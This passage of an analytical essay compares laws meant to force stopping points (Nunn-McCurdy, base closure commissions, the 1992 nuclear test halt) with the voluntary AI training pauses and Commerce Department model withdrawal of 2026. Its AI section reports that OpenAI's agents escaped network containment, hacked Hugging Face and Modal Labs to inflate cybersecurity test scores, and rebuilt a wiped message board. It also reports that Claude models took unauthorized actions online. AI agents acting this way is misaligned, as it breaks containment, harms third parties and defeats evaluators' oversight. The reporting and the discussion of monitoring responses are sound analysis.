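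Arkes and Blumer also asked people to imagine running an aircraft company whose rival had just introduced a better plane. When the company had already spent most of its research budget on its own version, most people chose to finish it. Far fewer chose to spend the same remaining money on the plane when the question mentioned no earlier investment. This is a less clean test than the theater ticket experiment, because a nearly exhausted budget also suggests that the plane is nearly finished.

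Barry Staw had shown in 1976 that personal responsibility can matter too. He asked business students to divide research money between two parts of an imaginary company. When the part funded first did badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited someone else's choice. Researchers call this escalation of commitment.

Neither kind of experiment closely resembles a vote in Congress. Theatergoers had spent their own money, and Staw's students had nothing to lose. Legislators spend public money and answer to voters, who may reward them for ending a wasteful project. Staw's result may apply better to an executive who personally approved a project, such as the head of an AI company building data centers, than to a legislature whose membership changes every two years.

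### Did the $2 billion change any votes?

By April 1992, Congress had provided about $1.3 billion for the collider. That month, GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) predicted that continued funding would become more likely as the investment grew, even if costs rose and other countries did not help. The House voted to end the project two months later.

The new members fit Staw's finding, since they had no earlier vote for the collider to defend. AIP reported in 1993 that a Democratic leader said the party's new members felt no obligation to finish the collider, however much had already been spent on the tunnel. But returning members also opposed it by almost two to one. Only 92 House members had voted to cut its funding in 1989, so many of the 200 returning members who voted to end it in 1993 must have supported it earlier or replaced someone who had.

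Supporters rarely seem to have used the money already spent as an argument. In the institute's selections from the June 1993 debate, four members defend the project on the grounds of scientific leadership, economic benefits, young researchers' careers and the government's credibility, but none mentions the $2 billion. The institute chose only a few passages, so other speakers may have raised it. Opponents used the project's spending record against it. John Dingell of Michigan, who led a House investigation, ranked the collider "among the worst projects we have seen in terms of contract mismanagement".

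Members therefore probably used the sunk-cost argument to justify votes they already wanted to cast more often than they were persuaded by it. Johnston, for example, became a supporter when his state stood to gain a magnet factory. The votes don't rule out a smaller effect, because the collider might have lost by more if Congress had spent less on it. They also don't show whether past spending would sway legislators more when a project is nearly finished and the people who approved it are still in charge.

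## Three laws meant to force a stop

The House ended the Super Collider by voting on that project alone, but Congress has also passed laws meant to make it easier to stop whole classes of programs. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Pentagon to report weapons programs whose costs rise too far. Since 2009, it has also required the Pentagon to end those programs unless it certifies that they should continue. Only about four have ended as a result. Between 1988 and 2005, commissions drew up five lists of military bases to close or shrink, and Congress let every list take effect. A 1992 law suspended nuclear test explosions, and the United States does not appear to have set one off since.

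### When a weapon costs too much

Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy wrote their law after large cost overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. At first it required little more than a report to Congress. Senator John Tower compared reporting an overrun after the fact to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". McCurdy expected bad publicity to make senior officials ask whether a program was still worth its new price, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*.

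The law applies to the average cost of each unit, calculated both with and without development and construction. A "significant" breach occurs when that cost rises at least 15 percent above the program's current estimate or 30 percent above its original one. A "critical" breach occurs at 25 percent above the current estimate or 50 percent above the original. The Pentagon must report both kinds to Congress, but only a critical breach can end a program.

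Suppose the Pentagon first expects a missile to cost $100 million and later raises its official estimate to $130 million. If the cost then reaches $150 million, it is only 15 percent above the current estimate but 50 percent above the original, so the breach is critical. Before 2006 the law ignored the original estimate, and the Pentagon could avoid a breach by raising its estimate in time. Closing this loophole put 11 more programs in breach.

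In 2009 Congress added what lawyers call a presumption of termination. After a critical breach, the secretary of defense "shall terminate the program" unless he certifies five things to Congress, according to the text in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*:

- the program is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would meet the military's needs;
- the new cost estimate is reasonable;
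- the program matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers can control further costs.

He must also explain what caused the overrun. If the program continues, it loses its most recent milestone approval, which is the Pentagon's permission to enter a stage such as full development. Officials must restructure the program and generally may not sign new contracts until it regains that approval.

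### Why so few programs ended

The secretary decides whether an over-budget weapon may continue, and he runs the department that chose the weapon and asked Congress to pay for it. He can delegate the decision to a subordinate. The decision does not need Congress's approval, and no outside body reviews his reasons.

Breaches have been common. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counted 74 breaches, 39 of them critical, in 47 programs from 1997 through 2009. The Congressional Research Service's list adds 13 critical breaches from 2010 through 2015. That makes about 50 critical breaches, and the service names four programs that ended after one: a Navy missile defense system in 2001, an Army scouting helicopter in 2008, a new presidential helicopter in 2009 and a military radio in 2011.

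Only the last two ended after Congress added the presumption, and the helicopter is a doubtful example of its effect. Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he wanted to cancel it, a month before the presumption became law. GAO could not tell whether cost breaches had caused the cancellation of the helicopter or of several other programs that ended after a breach, including the Army's Comanche helicopter. The law may therefore have contributed to some cancellations that nobody credits to it, but there is little evidence that the presumption forced the Pentagon to end a program it wanted to keep.

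*Six Programs Certified for Oversight Under Nunn-McCurdy Law* (Garamone, 2010) reports that the Pentagon certified six programs in one announcement in June 2010, including the F-35 fighter and the DDG-1000 destroyer. Gates had already promised to protect the F-35, so he was unlikely to end it.

The review also comes late. GAO found that nearly 40 percent of breaches occurred after the Pentagon had decided to start production, when it had fewer ways to change a design. Up to 255 days can pass between a manager's first suspicion of a critical breach and the secretary's certification. By that time Congress may have approved another year of funding.

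Managers can sometimes avoid a breach. A Marine attack helicopter program reportedly cut a planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 to avoid one. Grouping expensive items together can also hide cost growth. The first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had risen in cost by 22.9 and 24.0 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the larger program that included them had not breached the limits.

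The measure can also penalize a program that is doing well. The Pentagon cut its order for one small bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it needed fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the fixed costs of development were spread over about half as many bombs, so the average cost including development rose 17 percent. Congress later relaxed some of the penalties for this kind of breach.

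The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports that breaches averaged 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012, down from about 5.7 a year between 1997 and 2009. The law may have encouraged more honest estimates, but few analysts credit it for the decline. Tighter budgets and fewer new programs would also have reduced breaches.

The law covers only the largest programs, and the defense act for fiscal 2026 raised the spending threshold for that category. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expects fewer programs to face strict requirements as a result, which probably also means fewer Nunn-McCurdy reviews.

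### The Sentinel missile

The Sentinel program exceeded the limits by a wide margin and continued. Northrop Grumman is developing the Sentinel to replace the Minuteman III, a 50-year-old nuclear missile that the Air Force keeps in underground silos. On January 18, 2024, the Air Force told Congress that the Sentinel would cost 37 percent more than planned and arrive at least two years late, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *“Critical” Overrun of Sentinel ICBM Program Demands Government Transparency*.

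The required review found a much larger overrun. In July 2024, the Pentagon (now the Department of War) put the cost at $140.9 billion, 81 percent above its September 2020 estimate. The increase of about $63 billion was larger than the estimated cost of buying the whole Osprey fleet. The increase excludes the missile's new warhead, which Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* puts at another $15.9 billion.

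Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had delegated the decision to William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer. LaPlante certified that the Sentinel should continue but withdrew its approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure it. The Pentagon did not publish a report of the review, so outsiders could not check how it had compared the Sentinel with cheaper alternatives.

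Most of the cost growth came from the launch sites and command centers, and the Air Force has since changed its plans for them. It had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos but found many too old or too expensive to upgrade, so in 2025 it decided to dig 450 new ones. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that up to 120 of these may be on land the Air Force does not yet own. The Air Force has begun another environmental review. The Nunn-McCurdy cost review thus led to a larger construction project, though officials expect it to be cheaper than repairing the old silos.

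GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) describes the restructuring as a chance to correct early mistakes, such as starting without a finished design for the launch sites. In February 2026, GAO still considered the cost uncertain and expected the first test flight in March 2028, about four years late. The Air Force hopes to fly the missile in 2027 and put it into service in the early 2030s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*.

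The program has now gone more than two years without its development approval. Losey (2026) reported in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* that officials expected a new decision by the end of 2026. Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that the decision was near on December 5 but had not yet been made. Design work and tests continued in the meantime, although Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new cost figures were not ready.

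The delay has also complicated the argument that the Sentinel has no alternative. GAO reports that the Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. If it can do that safely, the need for a replacement was less urgent than the Pentagon believed. But GAO also warns that spare parts are limited, and the missile may not last much beyond 2050. A secretary who canceled the Sentinel would have to accept either eventually giving up land-based missiles or starting over on a new one. The law requires the Pentagon to consider this, but doesn't make it more willing to accept either outcome.

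### Putting every base on one list

Closing a military base used to be harder than canceling a weapon. A 1977 law required long studies before a major closure, and opponents could challenge those studies in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*, the law effectively ended the Pentagon's power to close domestic bases on its own, which helps explain why a decade passed without a major closure.

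In 1988 Congress tried a different procedure for closing military bases. In the later version, the Pentagon proposes a list of bases to close or shrink. An independent commission visits bases, holds hearings and writes its own list. The president must accept that list whole or return it to the commission. Once he accepts it, Congress has 45 days to reject all of it by passing a joint resolution. Otherwise the closures go ahead, and the Pentagon must begin them within two years and finish within six, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019).

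This procedure makes it very hard for members of Congress to protect one another's bases. Suppose a list would close bases in 60 of the 435 House districts. If the House voted on each base separately, the 60 representatives could agree to save all of them and offer other members help with unrelated bills. If the House could only reject the whole list, the 60 would need 158 more votes for a majority. Those votes would have to come from members whose own bases had survived, and who might lose them if the process started again.

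Opponents would probably need two thirds of both chambers to block the list, because the president has already accepted it and can veto a joint resolution. Members who lose a base can still vote against the list and tell their voters that they fought it. In October 2005, the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting that year's list.

Local campaigns continued, but they had to persuade the commission rather than trade votes in Congress. Some succeeded in 2005, when the commission removed the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, and the Portsmouth shipyard in Maine from the Pentagon's closure list.

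The commissions issued lists in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. The first four covered 451 installations, including 97 major bases, and the Pentagon finished the work on schedule in 2001. *Military Base Closures* (Lockwood, 2002) reports the Pentagon's estimate that these four rounds had saved about $15.5 billion after costs. By 2014 officials put the savings from all five rounds at $12 billion a year, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon must follow lengthy process to shutter bases* (2014). The Pentagon wanted to close more bases, so it had a reason to present the savings favorably, but the closures are not in doubt.

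### Why Congress has not agreed to another round

Congress gave the commissions only temporary powers, and the last of them expired in 2006. The Pentagon asked for another round in 2015, but Congress did not authorize one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Fast Track” Consideration of a BRAC Commission Report* (2015).

The 2005 round had made the idea less attractive. Its upfront cost rose from about $21 billion to $35 billion, partly because it moved many units between bases instead of simply closing bases. Some Republicans also remembered that in 1995, before he ran for reelection, Bill Clinton had tried to preserve jobs at two Air Force repair depots on the closure list, in California and Texas. If a president could soften the results for important states, the process was less fair than Congress had intended.

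Members also have a simpler reason to refuse a new commission. Voting for one puts their district's bases at risk before they know which bases will be on the list. In the early 1990s, the military was shrinking quickly and some closures looked unavoidable, so a neutral procedure may have seemed better than letting the Pentagon choose. Since then, members have been able to protect all their bases by doing nothing. The single list defeats local coalitions only after Congress has agreed to create a commission.

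### The 1992 halt to nuclear tests

By 1992 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear test explosions. The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, which design American warheads, used the tests to check new designs and look for faults. The laboratories' directors had influence with presidents. In 1978 they met President Jimmy Carter to argue against a complete test ban, and one of the directors later said they had changed Carter's mind.

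In 1992, Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell attached a halt on nuclear testing to an energy spending bill. President George H. W. Bush objected to the halt, but the bill also funded the Super Collider in Texas, and he signed it a month before the presidential election. The last American nuclear test had taken place on September 23.

The law banned all tests for nine months. It then allowed no more than 15 until September 30, 1996, mainly to make warheads safer. From then on it banned them entirely unless another country tested after that date. Before the law, opponents of testing had to win a vote to stop it, but now the laboratories and their supporters had to persuade a president to use the few tests still allowed or get Congress to pass another law.

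They did not persuade Clinton. In July 1993 he extended the halt, and he never used any of the 15 tests. Russian restraint made this decision easier, because the strongest argument for testing had been that the Soviets would gain an advantage if the United States stopped. Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in October 1991, and Boris Yeltsin continued the suspension after the Soviet Union broke up.

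Other countries' restraint mattered less. Clinton kept the halt in place after China tested in October 1993 and after France resumed testing in 1995, following a three-year pause. Neither country's arsenal was close in size to the American one. In 1996 the major nuclear powers signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which met the law's condition for lifting the ban. Since then, the United States has refrained from testing by presidential policy. The 1992 law started the halt, but it no longer required the five presidents who held office over the next quarter century to continue it.

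### What the laboratories got in return

In 1993 Congress gave the laboratories a large new mission, the Stockpile Stewardship Program, to keep existing warheads reliable without exploding them. Engineers take sample warheads apart and look for signs of aging. Supercomputers simulate how an aging part would affect an explosion, using physics and records of past tests. Scientists check parts of those simulations with giant lasers, X-ray machines and experiments on amounts of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction.

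The program kept weapons scientists employed on difficult problems, using some of the world's fastest computers. The Clinton administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on it. In 1995 Clinton announced that the laboratory directors had assured him they could maintain the arsenal without tests. This work was needed because of the halt in testing, unlike the F-35 orders that softened Lockheed's loss of the F-22.

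Clinton also ordered the Energy Department to remain able to resume testing within two to three years. Like Carter's B-1 test flights, the order kept a reversal possible, but no president has resumed testing.

Even with compensation, the laboratories were not enthusiastic about a permanent ban. When the Senate considered the test ban treaty in 1999, their directors were guarded about whether the new methods would always be good enough. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. The laboratories seem to have been more willing to accept a halt that a president could end than a permanent one under a treaty.

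It is also hard to know how much the money mattered. The Cold War had ended, the United States was building no new types of warhead, and tests were less useful than in earlier decades. The laboratories might have lost the argument even without a new program. But they would have had a strong reason to keep warning that the arsenal was decaying, and members of Congress would have had few other experts to consult.

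### The halt that ended in 1961

No law required an earlier pause in nuclear testing, which lasted less than three years. In August 1958, Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban. All three had stopped testing by early November. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume but promised to give notice first. Talks continued without an agreement on inspections.

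On August 30, 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest man-made explosion ever. The United States resumed underground tests on September 15. The size of the Soviet series showed that preparations had begun well before the announcement, while American officials had kept their own program much less ready to resume.

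The Soviets announced their decision openly, so better monitoring of explosions would not have kept the halt in place. It might have revealed the preparations earlier, but the halt failed mainly because Soviet leaders believed they would gain from testing. Both countries were still developing new warheads, and neither had computers that could replace much of what they learned from a test. By the 1990s Russia was short of money and had little reason to restart the race.

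The experience made American military leaders wary of any later halt. When John F. Kennedy negotiated a treaty in 1963 that banned all but underground tests, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked in return for safeguards, including strong laboratories and the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly if the Soviets cheated. Clinton's later bargain with the laboratories followed the same idea.

### What followed Trump's order to test

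In late October 2025, Donald Trump announced he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons. Some people thought Trump meant explosions, while others thought he meant missiles. Statements from the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the question. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

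The announcement still put pressure on Russia to end its restraint. In November, Vladimir Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for preparing possible tests. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. China could learn more from each new explosion because it has carried out only about 45, while the United States already has records of more than 1,000.

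The order does not appear to have led to a nuclear explosion by late 2026. On September 30, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment with allegations that China is testing in secret. "Decoupling" means setting off a bomb in a large underground space, which muffles the shock waves that foreign instruments could detect.

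The administration was also seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Better detection and site visits could support the halt by making secret tests riskier. But stronger evidence of Chinese tests would also strengthen the case for resuming US tests, especially since Trump had promised to test on equal terms.

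### Why two of the laws worked better

All three laws made stopping the default, but they differed in who could override it and how hard that was.

| Law | If no one acts | Who can override it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-McCurdy, since 2009 | A program with a critical breach ends | The secretary of defense, by certifying the program | Nearly all programs continue |
| Base closure commissions | Every closure on the list goes ahead | Congress, by a joint resolution that the president can veto | All five lists took effect |
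| 1992 test moratorium | Tests stop | At first, the president for up to 15 tests; later, Congress by a new law, or any country that tests | No known US nuclear test since 1992 |

The base closure law took the decision away from the members of Congress who had been blocking closures. It also had a powerful supporter in the Pentagon, which wanted to save money and still proposed most of the closures. Nunn-McCurdy relies on the Pentagon to act against a weapons program that it usually still supports and can save with a signature.

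Congress could copy the base closure method by sending every weapon with a critical breach to an independent commission and voting on its recommendations as one list. This would probably end more programs, but it would be riskier because the military can usually move a unit from one base to another but may have no substitute for a particular missile. Congress might reject the whole list to save one essential weapon, or refuse to create the commission.

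The law alone could not sustain the test moratorium, because its ban could lapse as soon as another country tested. The moratorium lasted because Russia also stopped testing, the laboratories had other work, and officials could tell fairly easily whether the halt was holding, since all but the smallest nuclear explosions are hard to hide. Between 1958 and 1961, the only one of these conditions firmly in place was that large explosions were hard to hide, which was not enough to sustain a halt.

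The end of the Cold War reduced the need for bases and new warheads, so the two more successful laws were probably only partly responsible for the results. But the 1988 base closure commission, which broke a decade-long deadlock, came before the Soviet collapse.

The AI speed limits and bans proposed in 2026 raise the same question of who may grant exceptions. If an official whose job was to stay ahead of China could certify a training run as essential to national security, companies would have good reason to expect approval.

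## The AI training pauses and the forced model withdrawal of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their training for at least two weeks, although no law required it. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline, but the order did not stop the company from training new ones. By September the heads of rival AI companies had publicly agreed that development should slow down. Bell and Boeing, by contrast, had spent years lobbying to keep the Osprey aircraft in production.

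### What OpenAI halted

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) that OpenAI was training and testing got past the network restrictions meant to contain them. The agents broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. At one point OpenAI wiped a message board that the agents were using, but they built another within days after testing resumed.

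OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21 and explained its response four weeks later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, which follows pretraining on a huge body of text, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. The company also stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed them one by one to decide which could resume.

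eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause narrower than the word implies. Smaller training runs went ahead while the largest one waited, and OpenAI announced no halt to pretraining or to sales of its existing models.

The two-week pause gave OpenAI time to isolate its research systems better and to monitor more of its training. Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models. For the largest run, the company also wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behave as intended.

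OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On August 7 it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that point, and that it had never before paused development over safety. Like the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the policy sets a threshold in advance and leaves the decision to continue with the organization that wants the program.

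Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the break-in and published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then the two-week pause had been over for at least eight days, and OpenAI had decided for itself when to resume.

### What Anthropic halted

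After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. An outside testing environment had mistakenly given the models internet access. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests.

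Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The company's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a smaller pause that covered "higher-risk" environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks during reinforcement learning. Anthropic also paused hacking tests of unreleased models, whether run by Anthropic or by outside partners.

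Most of the training resumed after Anthropic built a program to detect models trying to escape their environment. On August 31, some environments were still awaiting human review or a better version of the detector. Outside hacking tests resumed under new rules, which included sealing off the test environment and monitoring each run live. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, but most of the work had restarted before any outside reviewer reported, as had also happened at OpenAI.

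Anthropic had also slowed its own work in the spring, with much less publicity. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found faults in more than 10 percent of them. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

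Both companies were therefore able to stop valuable work for weeks when managers saw specific faults to fix. Such a pause can end once the new software is running. Deciding when OpenAI's largest run should resume is harder, because no agreed test can prove that a more capable model will behave well.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's pause as a possible model. She argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting for a fixed period. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the public has no assurance that either company will take enough time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

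### The order of June 12

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required a license before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it cut off everyone.

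In a letter that Reuters saw and the Miami Herald (2026) reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Another US company had reportedly told the government that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had uncovered only minor software flaws that rival models could also find. It said applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

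The order had two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets it require a license when a product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing this.

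Lawyers doubted that either ground supported the order. In three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

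Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely response that access to a model might amount to a transfer of the technology, because a foreign company can send the model huge numbers of questions and use the replies to train a competing one. The essay argues that this reasoning is strained, since export rules do not usually treat the possibility of laborious copying as a transfer. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The dispute between the government and Anthropic ended a week later without a ruling that settled these questions.

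Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On June 26, he let selected American organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks and fix them, DW reported. Anthropic also promised to work with the government on standards and on the release of these models. The letter did not explain that commitment, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

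The order stopped people from using two finished models, but it did not forbid training, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models. The order may have slowed development slightly, because Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to the company's best tools for two weeks. Mayer Brown warned that, under a broad reading of the order, companies might need licenses for foreign employees who build or maintain AI systems. A government could use that requirement to put heavy pressure on development, but it would be an indirect and legally risky way to impose a pause.

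Even so, the episode shows that a private AI product has little protection against sudden action by the executive branch. Dick Cheney withheld funding for the Osprey for years and still lost, because Congress had ordered him to spend it. Lutnick removed a product with hundreds of millions of users in one evening, and no one in Congress had voted for the removal or could quickly reverse it.

### The calls for a joint slowdown

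In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to unilaterally stop training if its models became too dangerous to develop safely. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

On June 4, Anthropic called instead for the option of a joint slowdown or pause. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems. AI might eventually design its own successors without human help, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to be able to slow or briefly pause frontier development before people lost control of AI, and they expected Anthropic to join if its rivals verifiably did the same. Quartz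 (2026) reported that Clark told CNN he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

They also explained why such a pause would be hard to arrange. Leading companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would need to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would settle disputes. Training runs are easier to hide than nuclear tests and "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, objected that the report never mentioned China. He thought a global pause was unachievable without it.

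In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording.

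Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that a group of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

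His plan had three steps. Each company would first let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and companies would then agree on common limits, and the United States would seek agreements with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). President Trump also pushed back.

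### What the November commitments would delay

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He feared that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and believed companies could build it safely. But he proposed a law requiring a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

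Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January or later. Parekh adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better protection against misuse.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effects of these measures. Delaying pretraining by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this estimate somewhat too low. The 14-day wait, if a company kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months, but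 Lifland stressed that the estimates for this measure were highly uncertain.

The pretraining delay has so little effect in Lifland's model because researchers keep improving their methods during it, as they would in any pause that lets them keep working. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, so he has a reason to find small measures inadequate.

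### Can one company slow down alone?

Supporters of a joint slowdown often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be better off if both held back, but each gains by continuing, no matter what the other does. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks OpenAI and Anthropic see their position this way. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

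People who say that no company can slow down alone may mean that it cannot stop or that stopping would achieve little. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B and stops for six months. B catches up after three months and takes the lead, so the world's most advanced AI is delayed by three months and A ends up three months behind. If both stop for six months, the delay is six months and A keeps its lead, provided that nobody else catches up. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A long pause by one US company would therefore cause little delay, and a joint US pause would delay the most advanced AI only until China caught up.

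This supports the claim that a single company cannot slow the whole industry for long, but it does not show that a company is unable to stop its own work. The Associated Press noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, September 2026) that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition rules before addressing safety. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

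Some critics think the companies should already have reached that conclusion. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to someone driving at 90 kilometers per hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, but revised this to 85 after reading the 14-day commitment. "You need to stop the car!" he writes. The comparison leaves out competition, which is the companies' main reason for continuing. But if a company believes its own work might kill everyone, it is a weak excuse to say that a rival would do the same work a few months later.

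The summer's pauses do not show how much a company loses by slowing down alone, because they were short and partial, and the two companies slowed down in roughly the same months. Investors have also reacted inconsistently. AI stocks fell after Amodei's September essay, but Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after it announced the November measures. A year-long halt would be a much harder test, since the company would still have to pay for expensive computing contracts.

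### When the builders ask for limits

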